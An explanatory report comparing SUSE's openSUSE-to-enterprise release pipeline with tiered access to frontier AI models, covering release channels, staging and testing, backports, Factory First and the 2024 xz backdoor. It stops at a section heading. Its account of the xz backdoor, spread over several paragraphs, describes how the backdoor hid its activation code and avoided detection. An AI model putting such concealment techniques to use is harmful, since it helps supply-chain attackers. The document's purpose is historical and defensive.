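# Software release channels and tiered access to frontier AI: what the SUSE and openSUSE pipeline can and cannot teach

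## What is the difference between a release channel and an access tier?

A release channel is a stream of software versions at a similar stage of testing, such as a browser's "beta" or "stable" version, and users choose freely among channels. An access tier is a level of permission that determines who may use a system and for what, and whoever controls the product decides who gets each tier. Developers can use either one to release a product in steps, and the phrase "tiered release" covers both.

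SUSE, a Linux company, releases software through channels. It builds SUSE Linux Enterprise (SLE), a slow-changing operating system sold with long support, from code that has first gone through the faster-moving systems of openSUSE, a community project to which SUSE contributes. The makers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now often use access tiers. They give a new system to some customers before others, or offer the public a more restricted version. The question is whether SUSE's pipeline is a good pattern for deciding who gets access to frontier AI. Nobody seems to have proposed this in print, so this report compares two documented practices rather than describing an existing programme.

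### Packages, distributions and streams

A Linux system consists of many programs by different authors. The central one is the kernel, which connects software to hardware. Others include compilers, databases, web servers and desktops. A package is one of these programs together with its build instructions, in the form in which a Linux system ships it. A program called the package manager installs, updates and removes packages. According to SUSE's packaging guide, it adds or removes all of a package's files in a single step, so an installation cannot stop halfway, and it can check beforehand whether the other packages that a package needs are present.

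That check matters because packages depend on one another. In a blog series on how it builds its products, SUSE likens a distribution, which is a complete operating system assembled from packages, to a construction of blocks in which changing one block often means adapting the others that rest on it. In the same series, SUSE said that SUSE Linux Enterprise Server (SLES), the server edition of SLE, had around 18,000 packages, a figure that is now some years old. SUSE had to build and test most of those packages for four processor families and release all four versions on the same day.

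Much of a distributor's work is therefore choosing which versions of programs to ship, and release channels grow out of this choice. Nearly every distribution includes the same well-known programs, but one distributor may ship last week's release of a database while another ships a version from two years ago with the known faults repaired.

SUSE takes most of this software from upstream, where code originates or arrives first, and SUSE's own products are downstream. *Upstream and downstream*, a page in the Ubuntu distribution's documentation, defines an upstream as a project that another project depends on, directly or indirectly. The terms are relative, like "parent" and "child". The Debian distribution is upstream of Ubuntu, and both are upstream of Kubuntu, a variant of Ubuntu.

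Red Hat, which also sells an enterprise Linux, occasionally bases Red Hat Enterprise Linux on a release of Fedora. Fedora is a community distribution that draws on the Linux kernel and many other projects and has a new version about every six months. Red Hat can also send fixes upstream, and it prefers to make them there first so that every product further down benefits. A company that keeps a fix to itself has to fit it again whenever the upstream code changes. SUSE's counterpart to Fedora is Factory, which SUSE describes as the code stream from which both openSUSE and SUSE make their distributions.

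### Weights, hosted access and safeguards

An AI model is not divided into packages in this way. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, make it the model it is, and anyone who has them can run it on suitable hardware. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Developers usually offer the most capable models through hosted access instead. The weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, and users send requests and receive answers over the internet.

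A company that hosts its model handles every request, which makes its safeguards possible. These include training the model to refuse some requests, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content) and monitoring how customers use the service. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, described developers combining such layers so that one failure does less damage. It also reported that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A company worried about a particular ability of its model therefore has reason to consider who the user is as well as what they type.

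When a model's weights are open, people can run it without going through the company. The 2026 edition of the same report, as summarized by the policy institute IISD, found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. An access tier, as the term is used here, therefore depends on someone keeping control of the system, but a release channel does not. Software that anyone may copy and alter can still have beta and stable versions, because those labels inform users rather than restrict them.

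### A beta browser and a bottle of acid

Google's Chrome browser is an example of ordinary release channels, and it has four. New code goes first into Canary, which is released daily with minimal testing and sometimes breaks. Changes that work well enough move through Dev and Beta, with more checks at each step, but some never get past Canary. Stable is the version most people know as Chrome. Users choose among the four, and on desktop computers they can run several at once. Chromium's *Chrome Release Channels* recommends this for trying the latest code while keeping a tested browser available. Canary users give up reliability to see new features early, and Google gets crash reports before a fault can reach its billions of Stable users.

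Google also uses staged rollouts, which resemble access tiers but don't screen users by character or purpose. Within a channel, a new version may go to only 1–5% of users at first, and Google pauses the rollout if its measurements show a problem. The first group is small to limit the harm a bug can do, and if nothing goes wrong, everyone else gets the new version.

A comparable case is strong nitric acid, which members of the public in Great Britain need a licence to buy at concentrations above 3% because people can use it to make explosives. Under the procedure in the Home Office's *Licensing for home users of poisons and explosive precursors*, applicants prove their identity, and officials check their criminal record and health. The Home Office generally refuses if a safer product would do the same job, so somebody who only wants to unblock a pipe will probably not get a licence. A licence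 lasts at most three years, and possessing the acid without one can lead to two years in prison.

Under the Home Office's *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons*, the seller must also compare the customer's licence with their photo identity document, check that the licence covers the substance and the amount, and then record the sale. Trade and professional customers go through a different check, which concerns their line of work. Permission can therefore depend on what the buyer plans to do as well as who the buyer is.

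Nitric acid is a mature product whose properties chemists have known for centuries, and another decade of testing would not make the licence unnecessary. The licence protects people other than the buyer from risks such as a bomb, which nobody can accept on their behalf. A channel mostly deals with risks to the person who installs the software, who can choose to accept them, such as losing a page when Canary crashes.

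The distinction is not exact, since a faulty update on a company's server can hurt customers who didn't choose the update. Still, it explains why letting people choose freely is usually good enough for a browser but not for an explosives precursor.

AI developers have borrowed from this second kind of rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes access restrictions as limiting a system to users with beneficial purposes and vetting their identity and trustworthiness. It takes its precedent from banking rather than software testing, citing the "know-your-customer" checks meant to keep out money launderers.

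### Four cells and a price

Maturity and permission are separate, so a product can have any combination of the two. The table classifies two Linux systems and two AI models by both. Its rows represent maturity, meaning how long a version has been tested and used before the customer gets it.

| | Open to all | Open to approved users |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested little** | openSUSE Tumbleweed (free); a public preview model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro (usually paid) | A new model reserved for vetted organisations, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 (paid) |
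| **Tested long** | SUSE Linux Enterprise (paid) | None of these four |

Tumbleweed is openSUSE's continuously updated distribution, and anyone can download it. It belongs in the upper row because its versions are new when users receive them. "Little" is relative here, since openSUSE tests each new package version before release and also tests groups of packages together. SLE changes slowly, roughly once a year, with disruptive changes reserved for major versions.

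The preview model is in the same cell as Tumbleweed for much the same reason. Google labels its Gemini models "stable", "preview" or "experimental", and in July 2026 it listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview. Customers may use a preview in production, but they may face tighter usage limits, and Google can retire the model with as little as two weeks' notice. A stable model usually does not change. These are release channels like Chrome's, because a developer can choose the preview without giving a reason and accepts some instability by doing so.

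Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work. The two versions are equally mature and differ only in what their users are permitted to do, so they illustrate an access tier more clearly than a model that is both new and restricted.

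Nitric acid would fit in the empty cell, and so would an AI model that had been in use for years but whose abilities still seemed too dangerous to offer to everyone. Newer models replace older ones so quickly that it is hard to say whether any will stay there long.

Products also move within the table, in different directions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon moved from right to left along the upper row. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported on 28 October that only selected cybersecurity defenders could use the model at first, and that Google wanted to gather feedback and work on its guardrails before a broad release. Thirteen days later, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Code that goes from Tumbleweed to SLE moves down the left-hand column instead.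 It gets older and better tested, and nobody needs approval to use it at any stage.

Google's stated plan for Carbon mixed the two ideas. It would collect feedback from early users, as a beta channel does, but choose those users by profession, as an access tier does. Proposals for AI governance mix them too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers: deliberately limited systems that people may use anonymously, stronger systems for registered users, and frontier systems for vetted organisations. Its general principle is that access should narrow as a system's capability and potential for harm increase, and should also depend on the system's "demonstrated safety". Demonstrating safety requires evidence about the system, whereas vetting requires evidence about the user. There may be good reasons to require both, but either requirement can be met without the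 other. For example, a well-tested model may be dangerous if an untrustworthy person uses it, and a trustworthy hospital may have no use for an unreliable model.

Payment is a third sorting rule, and it is easy to confuse with the other two, partly because companies also call their price plans "tiers". SUSE sells SLE by subscription. For one configuration on its price list, a year of Standard support, available twelve hours a day, five days a week, costs $799, and a year of Priority support, available around the clock, costs $1,299. Both prices include maintenance, patches and updates. The community distributions cost nothing.

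SLE customers pay largely for support within an agreed response time, rather than for better-tested code. openSUSE also offers Leap, a free fixed-release distribution that shares its core with SLE. The current version, 16.1, came out on 3 November 2026 (openSUSE, *Leap 16.1 Unites Traditional and Immutable Linux in One Release*, 2026). According to openSUSE's *Next Chapter Opens with Leap 16 Release* (2025), Leap 16 builds on SLES with identical source code and binaries, the finished files that a computer runs. Leap users get 24 months of free maintenance and security updates. Buying an SLE subscription doesn't show that a customer is trustworthy, and people who cannot pay can run much the same software anyway.

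An organisation must pass Anthropic's vetting as well as pay to use Mythos 5.2, which starts at $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. The British chemical licence also requires both approval and payment. Its £39.50 fee covers the cost of processing, and the Home Office keeps it even when it rejects an applicant.

The motives can overlap even where the rules differ. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that selective access lets the two companies keep dangerous hacking abilities away from attackers while also earning money from their strongest models. A short list of approved customers is consistent with both motives, so an outsider would need to know whom a company had refused, and why, to tell how much each motive mattered.

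## How does code get from openSUSE into SUSE Linux Enterprise?

A new version of a program normally has to enter Factory, the shared code stream, before SUSE will take it into SLE. Along the way, it goes through automated checks, test installations and review by a few people. openSUSE publishes the minutes of its release meetings, so outsiders can follow a package's progress. For example, in the winter of 2025–26, openSUSE had trouble moving systemd, the program that starts the other services on a Linux computer and keeps them running, from version 257 to version 258.

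### From a packager's own project to Factory

Packagers start in a personal project rather than in Factory, so their mistakes affect nobody else. The project is hosted on the Open Build Service, the system that turns source code into installable packages. Once the package works, they submit it to a development project, which covers one group of packages, such as the kernel, multimedia or the GNOME desktop, and has its own rules. openSUSE's *OBS to Git* page reports 265 development projects.

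The maintainers of the development project then ask for the package to go into Factory, which starts the reviews. openSUSE's *Factory development model*, an older draft, lists four. One script checks basic packaging rules, another checks the licence against a database of permitted ones, and a slower program examines the package in more depth. A person from the review team also looks at the request, and sometimes the security team does too.

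DeMaio (2025), in *Project Halfway there with Git Workflow Adoption*, wrote that openSUSE's testing must be able to handle up to 1,500 submissions a week. Most weeks seem to be quieter. Kocman (2025), in *openSUSE Release Engineering minutes October 15*, recorded about 980 accepted requests in one week, and Kocman (2026), in *openSUSE Release Engineering minutes January 28*, recorded only about 512 in three weeks. DeMaio's figure covers all submissions and Kocman's cover only accepted requests, so we can't calculate a rejection rate from them.

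### Rings and staging projects

openSUSE could hardly test that many changes one at a time, and separate tests would also miss the cases where two changes break each other. It therefore gives most attention to the packages on which the rest of the system depends. According to openSUSE's *Distribution development and maintenance processes*, the essential packages form two groups, known as rings. Ring 0 is the smallest system that can compile itself, and ring 1 adds what the two main desktops install by default.

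Every default installation includes systemd, so a new version has to go through a staging project, a copy of Factory where openSUSE can try out changes without harming the original. A staging manager decides which requests belong in the same project. If the new systemd stops a desktop program from compiling, the manager adds that program to the project, and the build service compiles the two against each other. It then makes an installation image and passes it to openQA, openSUSE's automated testing system. If the image works, all the changes in the project can enter Factory together.

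Packages outside the rings get less testing. The build service compiles them in a temporary project, but openSUSE runs no openQA tests on them at this stage. This makes sense, since a broken chess program affects only the people who use it, while a broken systemd can stop a computer from starting. As a result, the amount of testing behind a package in Factory varies a great deal.

### openQA and the Tumbleweed snapshot

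Version 258.2 of systemd got into Factory, but openSUSE then went back to 257.9. Kocman noted that the new version "needs work in tests". By the end of January 2026, version 258.3 was waiting for a security review.

Factory as a whole must also pass tests before users get it. The build service regularly produces a snapshot, and openQA tests it in everyday situations, such as installing it, upgrading an older system or setting it up beside another operating system. openSUSE has said a full snapshot takes about three hours. A snapshot that passes becomes the next Tumbleweed update. openSUSE News' *Tumbleweed Monthly Update* (2026) counted 17 in February, and openSUSE News counted seven in one week of November.

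When a snapshot fails testing, Tumbleweed users get no update. In October 2025, openQA rejected snapshots 1008 to 1012 because of a conflict between SELinux, which restricts what programs may do, and snapper, which saves the system's state so that an administrator can undo an update. In Linux Pro Magazine's *A stable and well-tested rolling release*, Richard Brown of openSUSE explained that developers can overrule a failed test and go ahead when they already know the failure is acceptable, for instance because it concerns an upgrade that openSUSE does not support.

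### The enterprise branch, beta and release

SUSE chooses when SLE branches from this stream. For SLE 15, SUSE described taking a snapshot of Tumbleweed and using it as a common pool of sources for the next versions of both SLE and Leap. After the branch, SLE changes much more slowly than Factory.

A package that has passed openSUSE's tests must still pass SUSE's own. SUSE builds SLE on an internal copy of the build service, where every new package version goes through review and staging again, with partly different tools. The project for a minor version of SLE 15 contained only the packages that needed a fix or an update, and it inherited the rest from earlier versions.

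The common base for SLE 16 is a code stream named SUSE Linux Framework One (SLFO). SLFO 1.2 supplies the base packages for both SLES 16.0 and Leap 16.0. According to openSUSE's *SUSE Code Streams*, a separate branch, slfo-main, holds the development code for the next generation of both.

Customers and partners see the enterprise version before it is final. In slides about the platform that preceded SLE 16, SUSE (2023) planned to publish snapshots, then a beta, a release candidate, a "gold master" candidate and the gold master, which is the version that ships. The beta phase was to start in October 2024, with room for feedback and some new features. SLES 16.0 came out on 4 November 2025.

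During this period SUSE's release managers review every code submission and discuss each pre-release with the quality assurance team. SUSE also leaves gaps in the schedule for extra pre-releases, which it needed when researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in computer processors. When the product is ready, SUSE locks its project. After that, SUSE can repair serious faults only through maintenance updates, which it checks in separate projects.

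Some packages also have to satisfy outside assessors. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic software, and each certificate covers only particular versions of a program, so SUSE keeps the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL, GnuTLS and libgcrypt at fixed versions (SUSE, 2026). A newer version of OpenSSL may have to wait for the next minor release even if it is better.

SLES 16.0 shipped with systemd 257, and so did Leap 16.1 a year later, according to *openSUSE Leap 16.1* (2026), an item on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. Both also used Linux kernel 6.12. Tumbleweed had kernel 7.3.3 within about two weeks of its release.

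### How the Git workflow operates

openSUSE and SUSE are moving their package sources to Git, a system that records every change to a set of files and lets people keep parallel versions, or branches. Each package has its own repository on a shared server, with branches for the distributions that use it. A contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge it into a branch. The table shows four of the official branches on openSUSE's list in May 2026. Package Hub, which appears in it, offers SLE customers extra packages that the community maintains and SUSE does not support.

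| Branch | What it contains | Accepts pull requests? |
|---|---|---|
| factory | Sources for Tumbleweed | Not yet |
| leap-16.1 | Community packages for Leap 16.1 and Package Hub | Yes |
| slfo-1.2 | Base packages for SLES 16.0 and Leap 16.0 | No |
| slfo-main | Code base for the next generation of SLES | No |

openSUSE's *Workflows* (2026) describes what happens to a pull request while a product is in development. A bot opens a matching request in the repository for the whole product, which keeps track of the package versions that belong together. Another bot builds the changed packages in an isolated staging project. It can also build the complete product, which then goes to SUSE's quality engineers for fuller testing. Once the reviewers have approved the change, the product's maintainer writes "merge ok", and the first bot merges both requests.

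openSUSE has a bot for recording a team's approval of a change. Gitea, the web software openSUSE uses, stores an approval under the reviewer's own name, even if the reviewer was acting for a team. An auditor may want to know that the security team approved a change, for example, not just that one of its members did, so the bot posts a standard comment on the team's behalf. openSUSE reserves the bot for cases such as certification, where a formal record is essential.

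Outsiders cannot submit changes to SUSE's base packages the way they can to community packages. *Community Refines Git Packaging Workflow* (DeMaio, 2026) attributes the separate procedures to certification requirements. Outsiders can instead file a request in Leap's feature tracker, which openSUSE reviews at weekly meetings. Kocman, Leap's release manager, then passes the request to SUSE's internal system or makes the change himself.

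Tumbleweed had not made the move by the spring of 2026, although DeMaio had expected it to be finished by the end of 2025. The new staging system first had to be able to handle Factory's weekly load. Under openSUSE's *Git Packaging Workflow*, packagers could already use Git in many development projects, but they still had to send finished packages to Factory with the older command-line tool.

### Factory First and its exceptions

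SUSE's Factory First policy requires anyone who wants to change SLE to submit the change to Factory first. The release team has enforced the policy since 2017 to stop developers from changing only SLE, which could often save them time. In the procedure SUSE described for SLE 15, a program checks whether each internal submission has a similar one to Factory. If there is none, the program rejects the submission, and the release team investigates and asks the developer to send the change to Factory.

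SUSE says it follows the policy to make use of the community and reduce maintenance work, since it would otherwise have to repeat its fixes whenever it took a new base from Factory.

Secret security fixes are an important exception. Software distributors often learn of a serious flaw under an embargo, an agreement to say nothing until a set date so that they can all prepare a fix. Lees (2019), who worked on urgent updates at SUSE, explained on an openSUSE mailing list why these fixes cannot go to Factory first. The public build service could not keep a package private, so preparing the fix there would have revealed the flaw. SUSE instead prepared and tested the SLE update internally, aiming to have it ready when the embargo ended. It could fully prepare the submission to Factory only after that date, and the submission still had to go through review and staging. Tumbleweed users could therefore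 get the most urgent fixes later than SLE customers and Leap users did.

The fixes may also differ. Lees said SUSE's customers are afraid of new releases, so SLE and Leap usually get a small patch, while Tumbleweed takes the new upstream version that contains the fix. On this account, Factory First requires SUSE to fix a security flaw everywhere, but not with the same code. Lees was replying to someone who had noticed that an update to bluez, Linux's Bluetooth software, came to Leap from SLE and seemed to have bypassed Factory. Lees conceded that the process might not have worked properly that time.

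SLE and Factory may also differ by agreement, for example when SLE keeps an older library that Factory replaced long ago. openSUSE's *Packaging for Leap* has a public table for recording these differences and the reasons for them, but the table's three rows contain only the word "Example".

It is less clear how strictly SUSE applies the policy to SLE 16. In July 2024, SUSE's vice-president of engineering for Linux systems wrote that Factory First was still policy and that SUSE swiftly corrected occasional violations (Mahoney, 2024). Mahoney had heard no talk of changing the policy. But that was sixteen months before SLES 16.0 came out, and the openSUSE document on the new Git workflows doesn't mention an automatic comparison with Factory. The policy has probably survived, since SUSE still has the same reasons for it, but the check that enforced it may have changed.

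### Why "test bed" is the wrong word for openSUSE

Factory, which openSUSE does not offer to users for download, could fairly be called a test bed, with SLE as the hardened product that comes out of it. That description fits Tumbleweed less well. openSUSE's *Portal:Tumbleweed/Intro* describes Tumbleweed as "ready and reliable for daily use". Its users do find bugs that would otherwise have reached SLE, but they run it because they want recent software. For those who just need a working system, openSUSE's *Portal:Factory* recommends Leap.

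Leap is free, but it is neither a preview of SLE nor a cut-down version of it. Up to Leap 15.2, openSUSE and SUSE compiled the shared packages separately from the same sources. Since version 15.3, Leap has used the binaries that SUSE built for SLE. Leap 16.1 and SLES 16.1 came out at the same time. The two are compatible, so developers can build and test a program on Leap and then run it on SLES.

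Changes also travel in the other direction. Developers working on SLE and Leap find faults that earlier tests missed, and they send the fixes back to Factory. Occasionally the enterprise product is ahead. SLES 16.0 introduced a new installer, Agama, in November 2025. A year later, when openSUSE announced Leap 16.1, Kocman was still looking forward to Agama becoming the default installer for Tumbleweed.

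Leap's reliance on SUSE's base can cause problems, because SUSE decides what the base contains. The KDE desktop is not a standard part of SLE 16, and SLES users can get it only from Package Hub. In April 2025, KDE stopped working in the development version of Leap 16 after packages disappeared from SLFO, according to minutes on the Linux news site LWN. openSUSE had to add the missing packages to Leap before it could build the product again.

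### What "hardened" means

By "hardening" SLES 16.0, SUSE mainly means security settings and features. The largest change is that SELinux is now on by default. An ordinary Linux system lets a program do whatever the user who started it may do. SELinux adds rules for each program, so a web server that an attacker has taken over may still be unable to read the company's payroll files. SLES ships with SELinux in "enforcing" mode, which blocks forbidden actions. The edition for SAP's business software uses "permissive" mode, which only records them.

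SLES 16.0 also has encryption methods that should withstand future quantum computers, which matters for data that somebody might copy today and decrypt years from now. SUSE has made its builds reproducible, so an outsider can compile the same source code and check that the result matches SUSE's package. This check would expose tampering on SUSE's build servers, but not malicious code already in the upstream release, such as the xz backdoor of 2024.

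None of this requires a separate enterprise product. In February 2025, nine months before SLES 16.0 came out, openSUSE News announced that new Tumbleweed installations would use SELinux by default.

"Hardened" can also cover extra testing, certification, a slow pace of change and a support contract. Leap users benefit from much of the testing but don't get the contract. SUSE also has a policy on which faults warrant a maintenance update. High-priority faults include the loss of customers' data, even in an extremely unlikely configuration, and anything an earlier security update broke.

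A "hardened" release can still contain recent packages. In its document on package lifecycles, SUSE sorts the packages in SLE 16 into three categories. "Stable" packages, such as the basic C library, must not change in a way that breaks other programs during the life of SLE 16, except in emergencies like a serious security problem. "Balanced" packages, which include systemd and the kernel, may change somewhat from one minor version to the next. "Agile" packages keep up with upstream even if that causes incompatibilities. They include the programming language Go and the time-zone files, which would give the wrong time if they were outdated.

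### How a backport is made

SUSE can keep an old version safe for years by backporting fixes, which means taking them from a newer version and adapting them to the older one. A fix usually comes as a patch, a short file listing the lines of code that a programmer removed and added.

Suppose version 5 of a program crashes when given a very long file name, and an attacker can exploit this. Upstream adds a line to check the length and releases version 5.1. SLE ships version 4, which has the same fault. SUSE's maintainer first tries to apply the patch to the old code. This may work if the surrounding lines haven't changed much since version 4. But the new line may call a function that upstream wrote only for version 5. In that case, the maintainer has to write the check another way or backport the function too, without changing how the rest of the program behaves. SUSE then tests that long names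 no longer cause a crash and that everything else still works.

Tumbleweed would take version 5.1, which is quicker. However, version 5 may also have new menus, different settings and faults of its own, and an administrator with a thousand servers may not want any of them on the day of an urgent security update. A backport avoids those changes but leaves SUSE with code that upstream never released and perhaps never tested. The older the version, the more backporting it is likely to need.

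SUSE also backports features. SLE 12 Service Pack 1 used kernel version 3.12.49, and SUSE added parts of later kernels at the request of customers and partners, for example to support new hardware. The version number of a SUSE package therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the package contains. A security scanner that checks only version numbers may report a flaw that SUSE has already fixed.

This work grows with the number of versions SUSE supports. When it supported two major versions, SUSE counted seven branches of code, including openSUSE as the upstream one. Inheritance reduces the work, because several minor versions of SLE 15 could share a package, and a single fix could then serve them all. For some software, such as WebKit, a component that displays web pages, SUSE releases a new version instead of backporting fixes.

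### Red Hat's version of the pipeline

Much of this is common to enterprise Linux. Red Hat also backports fixes, and between Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) it has CentOS Stream, a free distribution where it prepares the next minor version of RHEL in public. It aims to release a major version every three years, with a beta about six months earlier, and a minor version every six months, with a beta about one month earlier. The most distinctive feature of SUSE's system is Leap, which comes out together with SLES and contains the same binaries. Red Hat has no such community release. CentOS Stream runs slightly ahead of RHEL, so its users get changes before Red Hat's paying customers do. In 2023 Red Hat also limited public access to RHEL's source code. Factory First is also SUSE's own, although it resembles Red Hat's preference for making fixes upstream. Factory First applies that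 principle to the community distribution, and SUSE had a program to enforce it for SLE 15.

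## Does testing in the community first make the enterprise release safer?

Community testing makes SLE safer against new faults that ordinary use reveals within a few months. Early users find the fault, someone fixes it, and SUSE's customers never receive it. The delay before release to SLE gives much less protection against a deliberately hidden fault, and none against one so old that SLE already contains it. In March 2024, a backdoor in the compression program xz reached Tumbleweed but not SLE. In October 2026, two flaws in the programming language PHP affected both new and old distributions, because the faulty code was more than ten years old.

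### How the xz backdoor worked

A backdoor is hidden code that lets an attacker into a system. The person behind the xz backdoor had spent years building a good reputation and taking over the project, according to *What we need to take away from the XZ Backdoor* (Mueller, 2024). Mueller is the SUSE employee who packaged xz for Tumbleweed. The two malicious releases were version 5.6.0, in late February 2024, and version 5.6.1, on 9 March (Hackaday, *Security Alert*, 2024).

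Most of the malicious code sat in two compressed files that looked like test data and did nothing by themselves. The line that activated them was in the release archives that distributors download, but not in the public repository, where other programmers might have read it. When a distributor compiled xz, this line unpacked a hidden script from the test files. The script checked that it was running on Linux with the most common type of processor and GNU compiler tools, and as part of building a Debian or RPM package, the two main package formats. It added the backdoor to liblzma, the library through which other programs use xz, only if these checks passed, so anyone who compiled xz by hand got a harmless copy.

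The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, openSUSE and some other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, and systemd's library depends on liblzma. The backdoor could therefore replace a function that OpenSSH calls when it checks a login key. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, noted that this code ran before login and so probably gave the attacker access or a way to run commands.

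### Three weeks in Tumbleweed

Tumbleweed and the related MicroOS carried the malicious versions of xz from 7 to 28 March, according to *openSUSE addresses supply chain attack against xz compression library* (Meissner, 2024). The backdoored xz must have passed openQA to reach Tumbleweed users, which is unsurprising because it still compressed files correctly.

There had been warning signs. openSUSE checks the digital signature on upstream releases, and the key for xz had changed when the new maintainer took over. openSUSE accepted the new key because the previous maintainer had signed it. The new maintainer had also made a burst of changes shortly before version 5.6.0, with no obvious review, and had added test files that no test used. Mueller found all this quickly after SUSE received a hint that something was odd about xz. Mueller thought that without the hint, people would easily have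 disregarded the small change in the build process.

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while running sid, Debian's development version. He noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was also reporting problems in liblzma that the attacker had tried to get rid of in version 5.6.1. Freund traced both symptoms to xz, warned the distributors privately and published the findings on 29 March.

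By then openSUSE had already gone back to an older xz, but replacing one package was not enough. openSUSE used xz to unpack the source code of its compiler, which built everything else, so the backdoor could conceivably have tampered with the compiler. The team threw away every package the suspect compiler had built and rebuilt them from a safe backup.

Linux Compatible, a news site, listed warnings from Debian testing, Gentoo, Arch, Kali, Fedora 40 and Rawhide (Fedora's development version). Most of the affected distributions were very new or continuously updated. The backdoor should have stayed inactive on Arch and Gentoo, though, because the script checked for Debian or RPM packages and they use neither.

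### Tests, delay or luck?

The case resembles a natural experiment because two related distributions adopted new versions at different speeds, and only the faster one received the backdoor. But it is a single case, and we know about it only because somebody found the backdoor. A backdoor that passed through Tumbleweed into SLE without anyone noticing would not appear in the comparison.

openSUSE's tests and reviews let the backdoored xz through, so testing did not protect SLE. SLE was unaffected because it still had an older version. Its separate build system also helped. Meissner stressed that SUSE builds SLE and Leap in isolation from Tumbleweed, so even a corrupted Tumbleweed compiler would not have built SLE's packages.

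Delay helped only because someone found the backdoor in the meantime, and luck played a large part in that. Meissner and Segitz (2024), two members of SUSE's security team, said in their talk *The XZ Backdoor* that Tumbleweed contained it for three weeks before an outside researcher discovered it. That researcher was using Debian, so SLE benefited from early users of another distribution. Mueller believed that almost anyone else would have ignored the slow logins for months or years.

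If SUSE had started a new enterprise branch from Tumbleweed in mid-March, as it once did for SLE 15, the branch would have contained the backdoor. The Factory First rule would not have stopped it, because xz had come through Factory. Paying customers would probably still have been safe, because SUSE works on a new major version for many months before selling it, and Freund's warning would have arrived about two weeks after the branch. But SUSE would have had to clean up its enterprise build system too, and anyone testing an early snapshot would have been at risk.

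If Freund had not noticed the backdoor, the months of preparation might not have helped. SUSE could have tested and certified the backdoored xz and then supported it for years. The danger was real, because Fedora 40 was due out in April 2024 and Red Hat later based RHEL 10 on it. Mueller thought the attacker had timed the release with this in mind, since several distributions were in a critical phase and people were away on holiday.

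### How much does waiting help?

A version's soak time is the time it spends with early users before it moves to a more cautious group. In a simple model, each of *N* users has the same independent probability *r* of exposing a certain fault on any given day. After a soak time of *T* days, the probability that nobody has found the fault is (1 − *r*)^(*NT*), which is approximately exp(−*rNT*) when *r* is small.

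The table gives the result for two faults. The values are illustrative, not estimates for Tumbleweed or any other distribution.

| Early users | Soak time | Still unseen if *r* = 0.000001 | Still unseen if *r* = 0.000000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 21 days | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 20,000 | 1 year | under 0.1% | 99% |
| 50 | 1 year | 98% | over 99.9% |

With 20,000 users, a year is almost certainly long enough to find the easier fault, but three weeks is not. Fifty users would probably miss it even in a year. For the harder fault, even a year with 20,000 users makes hardly any difference. A long community test therefore removes most of the faults that people find by accident, but leaves the ones that almost nobody would find that way.

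The assumption of independence is generous, because if 20,000 people use a program in much the same way, the last 10,000 may find little that the first 10,000 missed. Skilled attackers can also lower *r*. The xz backdoor stayed inactive under some debugging tools and did not run when somebody started the login server by hand in an ordinary terminal. Most users had a close to zero chance of discovering it, while Freund, who was investigating odd behaviour, had a much higher chance. O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* made a similar point about the saying that enough eyes make all bugs shallow. One person was enough to catch the xz backdoor, but most projects have too few people watching, and perhaps none.

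In the model, users spend an average total of 1/*r* days with the fault before one of them finds it, which is a million user-days for the easier fault in the table. This average would be about the same if everyone got the software at once, because a larger group would find the fault sooner. Starting with a small group helps because fewer computers need attention afterwards, and they belong to people who have chosen to run newer software.

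The xz backdoor reached Tumbleweed users but not SLE customers. Meissner advised anyone whose Tumbleweed computer accepted remote logins from the internet to reinstall the system and replace any passwords or keys an attacker could have taken. openSUSE did not know whether anyone had used the backdoor, and said that checking an affected computer would probably not reveal a break-in. Tumbleweed users had agreed to take new software early, but that hardly meant they had agreed to act as a warning system for a commercial product.

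### How long do vulnerabilities survive?

Most ordinary bugs annoy somebody, who may report them. But a program with a security vulnerability may work perfectly until someone sends it input that no normal user would. Studies of old code suggest that the typical vulnerability survives much longer than any practical soak time.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, examined fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, over seven and a half years. They found that 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that time were already in the code at the start. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of these older vulnerabilities. The rate of reports fell over time, so the old code was getting safer, but slowly.

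Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated how long vulnerabilities had existed in several large open-source projects before programmers fixed them. The average was about four years, with around two for Chromium and seven for the encryption software OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as they would if people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate. With an average of four years, about 78% of vulnerabilities would remain after a year in the community release. The true share may be higher, because the study could count only vulnerabilities that somebody had found and fixed.

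A delay is still useful, since 22% is a worthwhile reduction and many ordinary bugs are also caught within a year. But these results give little reason to think that a version is free of serious holes just because it is a year old.

### The cost of staying on an old version

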